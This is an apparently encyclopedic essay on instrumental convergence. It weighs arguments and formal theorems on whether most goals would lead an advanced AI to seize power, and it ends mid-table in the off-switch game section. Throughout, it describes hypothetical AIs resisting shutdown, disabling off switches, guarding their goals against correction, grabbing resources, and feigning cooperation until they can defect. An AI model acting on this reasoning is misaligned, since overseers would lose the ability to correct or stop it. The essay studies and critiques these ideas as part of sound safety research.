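# Do most goals give an advanced AI an incentive to seize power?

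## What the claim says and how it was first argued

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that intelligent agents with very different aims would share some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use it to explain why a system built for a harmless purpose might still try to gain power over people. The thesis took shape between 2007 and 2012, in papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and people have argued about it since.

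The claim rests on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used tax returns to illustrate how people with different final goals can share an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone files a tax return for its own sake, but a novelist and a surgeon both file one because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most other things they care about.

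Bostrom began by arguing that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and he started there because there would be little to worry about if high intelligence brought good aims with it. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A mind could be very good at these and still care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom thought the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, since a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp those facts.

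Orthogonality concerns which goals an AI could have, not how likely real systems are to have them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the bare possibility and then reasoning as if hostile AI were likely. That criticism is fair of orthogonality on its own, but instrumental convergence offers a way around it, because if most goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals, it matters less which goal a system ends up with.

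### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) made the earlier of the two founding arguments. It appeared the next year in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Omohundro's running example was a robot that cares only about playing chess. He presented the argument in ten minutes at the conference and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks or theorem provers.

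Omohundro started with self-improvement. If a game-playing robot finds a faster search algorithm, it plays better in every later game. A botched change that shifted its goals would do harm for just as long, so the robot has reason to study its own design before altering it. Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid self-improvement, because a system with no access to its own code might build a second program to do the improved computing for it.

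From there he argued that the robot would want a clear utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Engineers may leave a system's goals buried somewhere in its code. But later versions of the robot will modify themselves too, and the present version has reason to spell out what they should aim at. Why a utility function, though, and not some looser set of wishes? Omohundro relied here on a theorem from economics. A rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

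EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of each outcome given the action, and U is its utility. An agent that does not behave as if it were doing this can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy, and never end up better off. Competitors in a market or in nature punish only the weaknesses they have already found, whereas a machine inspecting itself could remove the rest in advance.

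This is probably the weakest step. Bostrom pointed out that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, and that it saves some of the effort of making its beliefs coherent.

Once the robot has a utility function, it has reason to protect that function from change. If someone rewrote the robot to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its current utility function. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might have an unusual utility function that refers to the function's own stored contents. It might delete parts of a very large function to save storage. Or it could gain in a conflict by visibly changing its function to value revenge, because the threat deters attackers.

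Self-protection needs the least argument, because a robot can't play chess if someone has unplugged it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, while some adults in his audiences had shouted at him over it. The last drive is to acquire resources. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and the chess robot could also spend money on chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that the robot therefore has reason to break into computers and rob banks, and to permanently stop a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it.

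Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The chess robot turns to murder because nothing in its utility function counts against murder, and a large enough penalty would change the result. Omohundro recommended building machines with cooperative goals and backing those goals with laws and enforcement. His argument is therefore about goals that leave out most of what people care about, and how widely it applies to advanced AI depends largely on how common such goals will be.

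### From useful to likely

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people do things like filling out tax forms without feeling an inner urge to do them. He instead described some instrumental values as convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many circumstances, which implies that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

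The list shares much with Omohundro's, but Bostrom spent more time on cases where it fails. Software that can copy itself may care little whether any one copy survives, as long as its goals are preserved. An agent with reliable advisers has less need to be intelligent itself. An agent that faces equally strong competitors, or has no easy way to expand, may find that extra resources aren't worth the effort of getting them.

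He saw far fewer limits for a superintelligence with no rivals. Even one whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it cared about. A machine whose goal was to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate with people for years, then turn against them once it expected to calculate more decimals without them.

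A lot hangs on the word "implying" in Bostrom's definition. Before it stands a statement about what would help; after it, a statement about what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a stronger claim that fears of an AI takeover require. Applied to power, they come to this:

| Claim | Content | Thorstad's term |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness claim | Power would help achieve most final goals | Goal Realization |
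| Pursuit claim | Most intelligent agents would in fact pursue power | Goal Pursuit |
| Takeover claim | Most intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |

In Thorstad's example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Omohundro's chess robot could also use the money, and it would rob the bank because it has none of these other values. The pursuit claim therefore needs a premise about agents' other values that the usefulness claim does not supply.

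The takeover claim needs still more support. Many people pursue money, but few rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control of humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. Yet Thorstad thinks the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI, including the longer argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, relies on this claim. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the formal proofs that researchers have since offered establish it.

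The bank example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, but not that machines will resemble Thorstad. His scruples are those of a person who grew up among other people, and if orthogonality is right, nobody can assume that an AI will share them. Defenders of the pursuit claim need to argue that advanced systems will probably lack such scruples or hold them too weakly, while anyone who wants to dismiss the danger altogether needs to argue that these systems will have them.

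### Ambition without instinct

Some critics reject the argument as a projection of human ambition onto machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Shermer (2017) quotes this with approval in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Pinker argued more fully in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that humans have both the ability to reason and a wish to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. He argued that engineers could design a system that is brilliant and as selfless as the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

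In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued from biology that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination any more than horns do. They pointed to female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and to orangutans, which live mostly alone and whose females do not seek dominance. They also argued that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection.

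This is a good reply to films about power-hungry robots, but a much weaker one to Omohundro and Bostrom, who never assumed that an AI would crave power. Bostrom opened his paper by warning against reading human motives into machines, and Pinker's premise that being smart is different from wanting something is close to the orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is over whether an agent must desire dominance for its own sake to have a reason to seek it.

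In a Facebook thread under LeCun's post about the article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that it does not. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and The Next Web (2019) covered the exchange that October. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

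Suppose the coffee is worth a reward of 1 and the human will switch the robot off with probability *p* before the coffee arrives. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even though nobody has programmed the robot with fear, hatred or an instinct to survive.

Zador objected that killing people would invite retaliation against a real robot, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could put a force field around its off switch and leave everyone alive. In the toy model, retaliation amounts to a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so pressing is worthwhile only when *p* is larger than *c*. Russell replied that his result held for the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Both replies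 are correct. His model shows that an incentive to resist shutdown can arise without any instinct, but it leaves open how far a robot would go when resistance is risky, and Zador's objection has real force on that question.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build a superintelligence are foolish enough to give it an objective with no safeguards. He also argued that the robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that competent designers would keep a way to add new terms to the objective. He added that even a very intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing resources.

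Later in the thread, he agreed that designing good objectives is hard and that there will be mistakes. He also agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must stay open to correction. But he maintained his main points: simple terms in the objective would prevent the behavior Russell feared, instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired ones, and there is no high risk of building an existential threat by accident.

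LeCun offered Facebook as evidence that correction works, because the company had stopped maximizing clicks when problems surfaced. Russell took the same story as evidence for his side, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. A news feed also does not resist when engineers change its objective, but an agent that cared about its present goal and could foresee the change would have a reason to prevent it, an argument that goes back to Omohundro. LeCun's remedy works only while people can still change the system's objective.

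Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, wrote that the question came down to whether people can handle misaligned values, and that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. Alex Turner criticized all sides in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He wrote that they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it, given what one believes about its objective.

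### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021) object instead to the argument's logic. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* reduces the standard case to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the first premise relies on general intelligence, which is the human kind and more of it, and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. They find the second premise, orthogonality, plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that someone has already set. The conclusion does not follow if "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

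Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who fear AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never that some things matter more than winning at Go. Russell's coffee robot raises the same puzzle, because it has to consider more than coffee to notice that it can't fetch coffee when it is dead. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that its reasoning would extend that far but not to its own goal.

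The mathematician Olle Häggström answered within months that the machine need not stop. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he imagined an AI with the goal of making paperclips that wonders whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips, and switching would nearly always mean fewer of them. It would switch if a stronger machine offered it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip in reach if it refused. Likewise, the Go program can consider the idea that killing all humans has negative utility, but it judges the idea false because, to this program, utility means games won.

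That seems enough to rebut the charge that the argument is invalid. A system that plans well enough to outmaneuver people can also understand ethics, but understanding an ethical argument is different from caring about it. Häggström admitted that his reply would fail if three contested philosophical positions were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them.

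He also admitted to some circularity. If an AI gave up paperclips for something worthier, he would say that paperclips had never been its final goal, which presupposes that an AI can have a stable final goal. That assumption matters even to someone with no interest in moral realism. People do revise their deepest aims, as Müller and Cannon stress, and it is an open question whether a real AI would have one fixed goal that all its reasoning serves, since that depends on how people build it. Müller and Cannon still accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

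## What the power-seeking theorems prove about most goals

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, which can be answered with counterexamples. A robot whose only goal is to be off, for instance, has no reason to guard its off switch. Several researchers have tried counting such goals to find out how unusual they are.

In a small example of the method, an agent can either shut down or stay on and then choose between two end states, X and Y. It remains permanently in whichever of these three states it reaches. The agent's final goal is represented by a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number. Here the function assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, one to each, so there are six possible reward functions.

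| Shutdown | X | Y | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Shutting down is best in two rows and staying on in four, although no row includes a wish to survive. If staying on led to nine end states, shutdown would have the top reward only one time in ten. This is a counting argument, which infers that something is likely because it holds for most possible goals. The arithmetic is correct, but going from "most possible goals" to "probably" needs a further premise, and much of the later criticism is about that step.

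### POWER and the main theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues turned this kind of count into a general theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. They used Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for the coffee robot, with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward possible under a given reward function. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. When γ is 1/2, a reward on the next turn counts half as much as one now.

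They took power to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it like this:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V<sub>R</sub> is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect from state *s* onward under reward function R, and E averages over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change the reward it gets there. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

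Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state collects the same reward *r* on every turn, for a discounted total of *r*/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first *r* leaves γ*r*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER gives *r* again. Since *r* averages 1/2, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. In the state with the most options, the agent can either stay put or move to a neighboring state and stay there. That state's POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random rewards. A third state has a neighbor that the agent can visit but not stay in, and for a very patient agent the third state's POWER is 7/12.

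These values depend on the uniform draw. Under a distribution in which only shutdown is ever rewarded, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most" by permutation. Reassigning a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way produces a set of versions, such as the six rows above. An action tends to be optimal if, for any reward function, at least as many of these versions favor it as favor its rival.

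One of the theorems is that if one action leaves open a copy of every option that a second action does, plus something extra, then the first action leads to more POWER and is optimal for most reward functions. In the proof, swapping rewards between matching states pairs each reward function that makes the second action best with a different one that makes the first action best. The first action is therefore best for at least as many reward functions as the second.

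Exact copies are rare in practice. The paper's main theorem requires less, but it covers only agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Such agents tend to end up in the larger set of lasting outcomes, so they tend to avoid shutdown where shutdown is a single dead end. In the video game Pac-Man, dodging the ghosts is best for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. A 2019 blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, explains the theory using tic-tac-toe with random rewards on the final boards. In one position, a move that keeps five final boards within reach is best for half of all reward functions, while each move that ends the game is best for a tenth.

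The definition of POWER does not guarantee that most reward functions favor the action leading to more POWER. Turner and colleagues give a case where they don't. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and access to three lasting outcomes. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and access to only two of those three. Yet the first action is optimal for just 1/3 of reward functions and the second for 2/3, because an agent that wants one of the two shared outcomes reaches it sooner by taking the second action.

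POWER also measures what a perfect agent could do, which can be very different from what people usually mean by power. For example, some sequence of choices would lead any person to buy a winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that farsighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also cautioned that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

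### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Trained systems rarely find the optimal policy. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the result doesn't need one. What matters is whether changing the settings of a decision procedure can redirect it. Write p(off | θ) for the probability that an agent shuts down when its settings, such as its utility function, are θ. The procedure is retargetable if there is a rearrangement φ of the settings that reverses every preference for shutdown:

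if p(off | θ) > p(on | θ), then p(on | φθ) > p(off | φθ).

At least as many settings then favor staying on as favor shutting down. If *n* rearrangements do this without overlapping, at least *n* times as many settings favor staying on as favor shutting down. In the six-row table, *n* is 2, and four rows favor staying on while two favor shutting down.

The theorem covers any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. This includes satisficing, which means settling for any outcome that is good enough, so satisficing doesn't remove the tendency to stay on. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among end states with a reward of at least 2. In the two rows where shutdown has reward 1, it always stays on. In the other four, it is equally likely to shut down or stay on. Averaged over all six rows, it shuts down a third of the time, the same as a maximizer. The theorem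 does not cover an agent that shuts down whatever its settings are.

Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple. Far more game screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so a planner that aims for a randomly chosen final screen will nearly always leave. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, explores so poorly that no choice of reward for keys and swords will get it out of the room. An algorithm that explores well enough to find both will go for whichever earns more reward. Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, and they speculate that the tendency to seek power will grow as a result.

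The tendency depends on what is rewarded. Suppose the player dies at the start unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most of them favor climbing down, because surviving lets the player reach the rest of the game. If they depend on the first button the player presses, most favor one of the other four buttons, and the player dies. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second kind of agent less worrying but also less useful. Still, the example shows that the theorem implies something like self-preservation only for goals about outcomes.

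### Taking what belongs to others

Neither paper models the people an AI might take power from. An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), comes closer. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state, and gives an agent a stock of resources to use across them. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for each region, and it may not care about some regions, including the one where people live.

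Extra resources can only add to what this agent can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares called a plan a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and returns whatever it borrows, as building solar panels does. They showed that an agent can add such a plan in a region it is indifferent to without losing any utility, as long as the plan draws only on resources the agent isn't using elsewhere. If the new resources allow a better result somewhere else, the agent has a reason to add the plan. It will trade with others only when trade gains it more than taking by force. Its indifference to people therefore doesn't protect them, contrary to the suggestion that a powerful AI would simply leave humanity alone.

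But the result depends on that indifference, and on the agent being able to take resources easily. Only one agent in the model makes choices, so nobody organizes a defense. The model also assumes that resources are useful for what the agent wants, and the later theorems were partly an attempt to avoid this assumption.

### From permuted rewards to real agents

None of these results proves the takeover claim. The theorems of 2021 and 2022 are about staying on and keeping options open, and Thorstad argues that neither is the same as disempowering humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't simply turn off an AI that already wanted to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to. POWER in the formal sense also means being well placed to pursue one's goals, whatever they are, and those could be saving the whales or drinking green tea.

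A second objection concerns how the theorems count states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it, which would give designers an easy way to make an AI harmless. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same and value Dreamland no more than shutdown. In that case, the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to whether an agent will choose it, which weakens the original argument too.

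Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, which is the better one. Defenders can accept it and keep part of the result by counting only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. An agent that wants paperclips will find far more such differences in the outside world than in Dreamland. But this adds a premise about what AIs will want, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed not to need one. The result also depends on how states are defined. If each state includes a log of every action so far, the possible futures form an evenly branching tree. With independently drawn rewards, every state then has the same POWER, and the tendency to seek power disappears.

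Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and we can learn little about it from permuted versions of those values. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, this person would prefer to rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most permutations rank a crime highest, but the person is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that learns its values from reasonably good training may be no closer to having the permuted values than this person is.

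Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this. They wrote in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others, and elsewhere that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how often designers fail and in what direction, which counting permutations can't establish.

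The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has asked what follows if we assume very little about an AI's desires. According to Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Gallow's paper *Instrumental Divergence* finds only a few tendencies: preserving options, preserving current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. The first two resemble items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, which partly supports those lists, but seeking power over people is not among the tendencies Gallow finds. He argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. But people with an off switch also threaten an agent's options, and which effect is larger depends on the agent and its situation.

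### Reward and what a system wants

Turner later became one of the sharper critics of this research. On May 16, 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He objected to the post's account of reward.

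The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, reward is a score that the training algorithm uses to adjust a neural network so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. This doesn't ensure that the network will try to get reward. A robot that earns reward for bringing coffee might come to care about coffee, or about pleasing whoever drinks it, or it might have a set of habits and no overall goal. We can't determine which of these training has produced by working out the optimal policy for the reward function.

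The mathematics may still apply to whatever goals a network acquires. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that very capable systems may plan toward goals represented inside the network, and that different rewards would instill different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have since proved a version of the result for trained agents. But if the goals that matter are internal, we need to know how likely training is to produce each one, and those probabilities could be very different from the ones we get by counting every permutation equally.

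### Danger in the plans themselves

Another argument tries to avoid the question of goals altogether. It is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagined drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all possible plans that would succeed at some enormously ambitious task, such as inventing a way to run fast copies of human brains on computers. He thought that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, because only a small minority of such plans are safe. On this view, the danger comes from the task and doesn't require an agent that hates people.

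This differs from instrumental convergence as the theorems present it. They count goals and ask which actions most of them favor, whereas Bensinger counts plans and asks what most of the successful ones involve. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, calls Bensinger's version "success-conditioned convergence". He replies that it still depends on how an AI chooses among plans, which he calls its psychology. Bensinger's random draw is one way of choosing. Another is to take whichever plan is most likely to work:

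*f*(Plans) = argmax<sub>*p* ∈ Plans</sub> SuccessProbability(*p*)

An AI that follows this rule may well choose a dangerous plan if the safe plans are less reliable. An AI that considers only safe plans will not, but it will succeed less often. Turner calls the difference in their chances of success the alignment tax. Its size depends on the world, but whether an AI accepts the lower chance of success depends on the AI's psychology. The danger comes entirely from the task only when no safe plan exists, as with a task like torturing everyone forever.

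Turner does not conclude that advanced AI is safe. He allows that training a system hard for success might produce one that picks dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so common. But that would be a claim about training, and people would have to support it with arguments about training.

A commenter on the post replied that a count can be a good explanation even when the method of selection matters in principle. Suppose two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangements are that lopsided. A device could in theory track every particle and move the door at the right moments, but that possibility doesn't make the count a bad explanation. Likewise, if most plans that achieve some great feat would kill everyone, that could explain why real attempts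 would go badly, even though a safe AI is possible. The commenter took no firm position on whether the two cases are alike, and argued only that Turner hadn't shown them to be different.

That is a fair reply to the claim that counting plans is uninformative. But counting every arrangement of the gas equally predicts what will happen because collisions thoroughly scramble the particles and nobody is trying to steer them to one side. AI developers do try to steer their systems toward some plans and away from others, so the count is a good guide to the outcome only if that steering is too weak to matter.

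## Which goals and agents would have reason to seize power

Developers might steer an AI away from seizing power without giving it perfect values. They could build a system with no consistent goal, or give it a goal too small to be worth fighting over. They could leave it unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to ask. Or they could make working with people more rewarding for it than attacking them.

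### Coherence and money pumps

It may be impossible to build a highly capable system with no consistent goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument for this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Like Omohundro's traveler between three cities, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep swapping one for another. If it pays a penny for each swap, traders can keep taking its money, which philosophers call a money pump.

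Yudkowsky also imagined a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million to save one life but turns down equipment that would save three for $100,000, moving the money would save more people. When no such change can save more lives, the administrator is choosing as if every life had the same price, even if the administrator would be horrified to name one. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that doesn't waste what it values will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility. A superintelligence might still make mistakes, but if they are too subtle for people to notice, it will look coherent to us.

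In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. The robot is coherent by that standard, but it has no use for money or power. So coherence leads to power-seeking only if we also assume that the agent cares about the kinds of outcomes that power can bring about.

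Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered that an observer can always find a utility function that fits an agent's behavior, but the agent may still be in conflict with itself. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and still can't go to the morning classes. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but more likely it wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently. If so, the assistant or its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and the repaired version will probably pursue those ordinary goals more effectively and is unlikely to adopt a strange goal such as twitching.

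I find that persuasive as a claim about probabilities, which is all Grace meant it to be.

 

She conceded that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Training can add to the pressure, since a system that developers reward for results will score badly if it goes in circles. This added pressure comes from developers' choice of what to reward rather than from a theorem.

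The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in 2023, in *There are no coherence theorems*. One of the four axioms behind the standard expected utility theorem is completeness, which requires that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but often it wouldn't. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps can't be maximizing expected utility.

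A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album for the egg and a dollar, then the egg alone for the album, which would leave the agent a dollar short. The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, it keeps the album once it has given up the egg and the dollar, and it never has to act against its preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to defend all four axioms, but Thornley points out that the arguments for the other three assume completeness.

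A commenter thought Thornley's title was misleading, because avoiding money pumps does rule out circular preferences. But the two agreed on the more important point that coherence alone isn't enough to show that AI is dangerous. Showing that also requires an argument that AIs will have goals.

### Agents, services and imperfect values

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith set out what an AI needs in order to seek power as a means to something else. It must make plans, compare them by some standard, and stick with the chosen plan long enough to carry it out. The plans it considers must include some that involve gaining power. A language model might be able to plan without its plans driving what it writes. But companies want AIs that can design experiments, finish week-long coding projects and run businesses, and this demand is the best argument that AIs will meet these conditions. Carlsmith thought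 that the agents of 2025 already met many of them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that people could build many AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a circuit and another check it for faults, and neither would need plans for the world at large. Drexler thought people could automate even AI research this way.

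The usual reply is that companies have a commercial incentive to build agents. A customer who has to connect a dozen services and approve every step will be tempted by a competitor's product that does the whole job. Carlsmith agrees that people could get a lot of useful work from systems that aren't dangerous agents, and that building an agent from separate parts might make it safer, but the assembled system can still be an agent. Drexler's proposal shows that great capability doesn't require a single ambitious planner, but it doesn't give companies a reason to stop building one.

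In a 2022 list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk, Grace similarly argued that useful systems might be only weakly goal-directed. Like people, they might tend to push toward certain outcomes without reorganizing everything around them. She also doubted that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. She pointed out that image generators learned what human faces look like from examples, and they include noses even though nobody specified that faces have them.

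Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent searches for whatever ranks highest by its values. Searching for the image that a neural network scores as most face-like may produce something that doesn't look like a face at all. They also expected economic pressure to favor systems that pursue goals more strongly.

Flaws in an AI's values matter more the harder it optimizes for those values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that even minor flaws could be disastrous in a system that optimizes the long-term future as hard as it can. He thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse to go rogue. Such an AI needs to reject certain actions, and it can do so reliably even if its reasons would seem strange to a person. But an AI with some long-term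 aims might look for a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover, and strange motives make it harder to predict when it will find one.

### Small goals and short deadlines

Power takes time to acquire and use, so an AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has little reason to break into a data center. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the unlimited future. Many useful tasks are short, but some take years, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow over five years. An AI might also come to care about a longer period than anyone intended. If it learns to avoid harm, for example, it might come to care about harm centuries from now.

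Modest goals are less reliable protection. Suppose an AI wants one paperclip to exist and is 99% sure it has made one correctly. To keep it from rechecking forever, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, its designers could tell it to stop once it is 95% sure. Making the paperclip and then stopping would be good enough, but so would making it and then taking over the factory, and the goal gives the AI no reason to prefer stopping. This is why the theorem about retargetable agents also covers agents that settle for "good enough".

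Still, such an AI has very little to gain. If total control would raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, and it would lose the paperclip if it failed, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99.1% (0.99 divided by 0.999). A small goal can give an AI that might fail a reason not to attempt takeover, but it offers much less protection against an AI that is certain to succeed.

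### Uncertainty and the off switch

Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch because it is certain that only coffee matters. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley modeled a robot without that certainty in what they called the off-switch game. The robot wants whatever the human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

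Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
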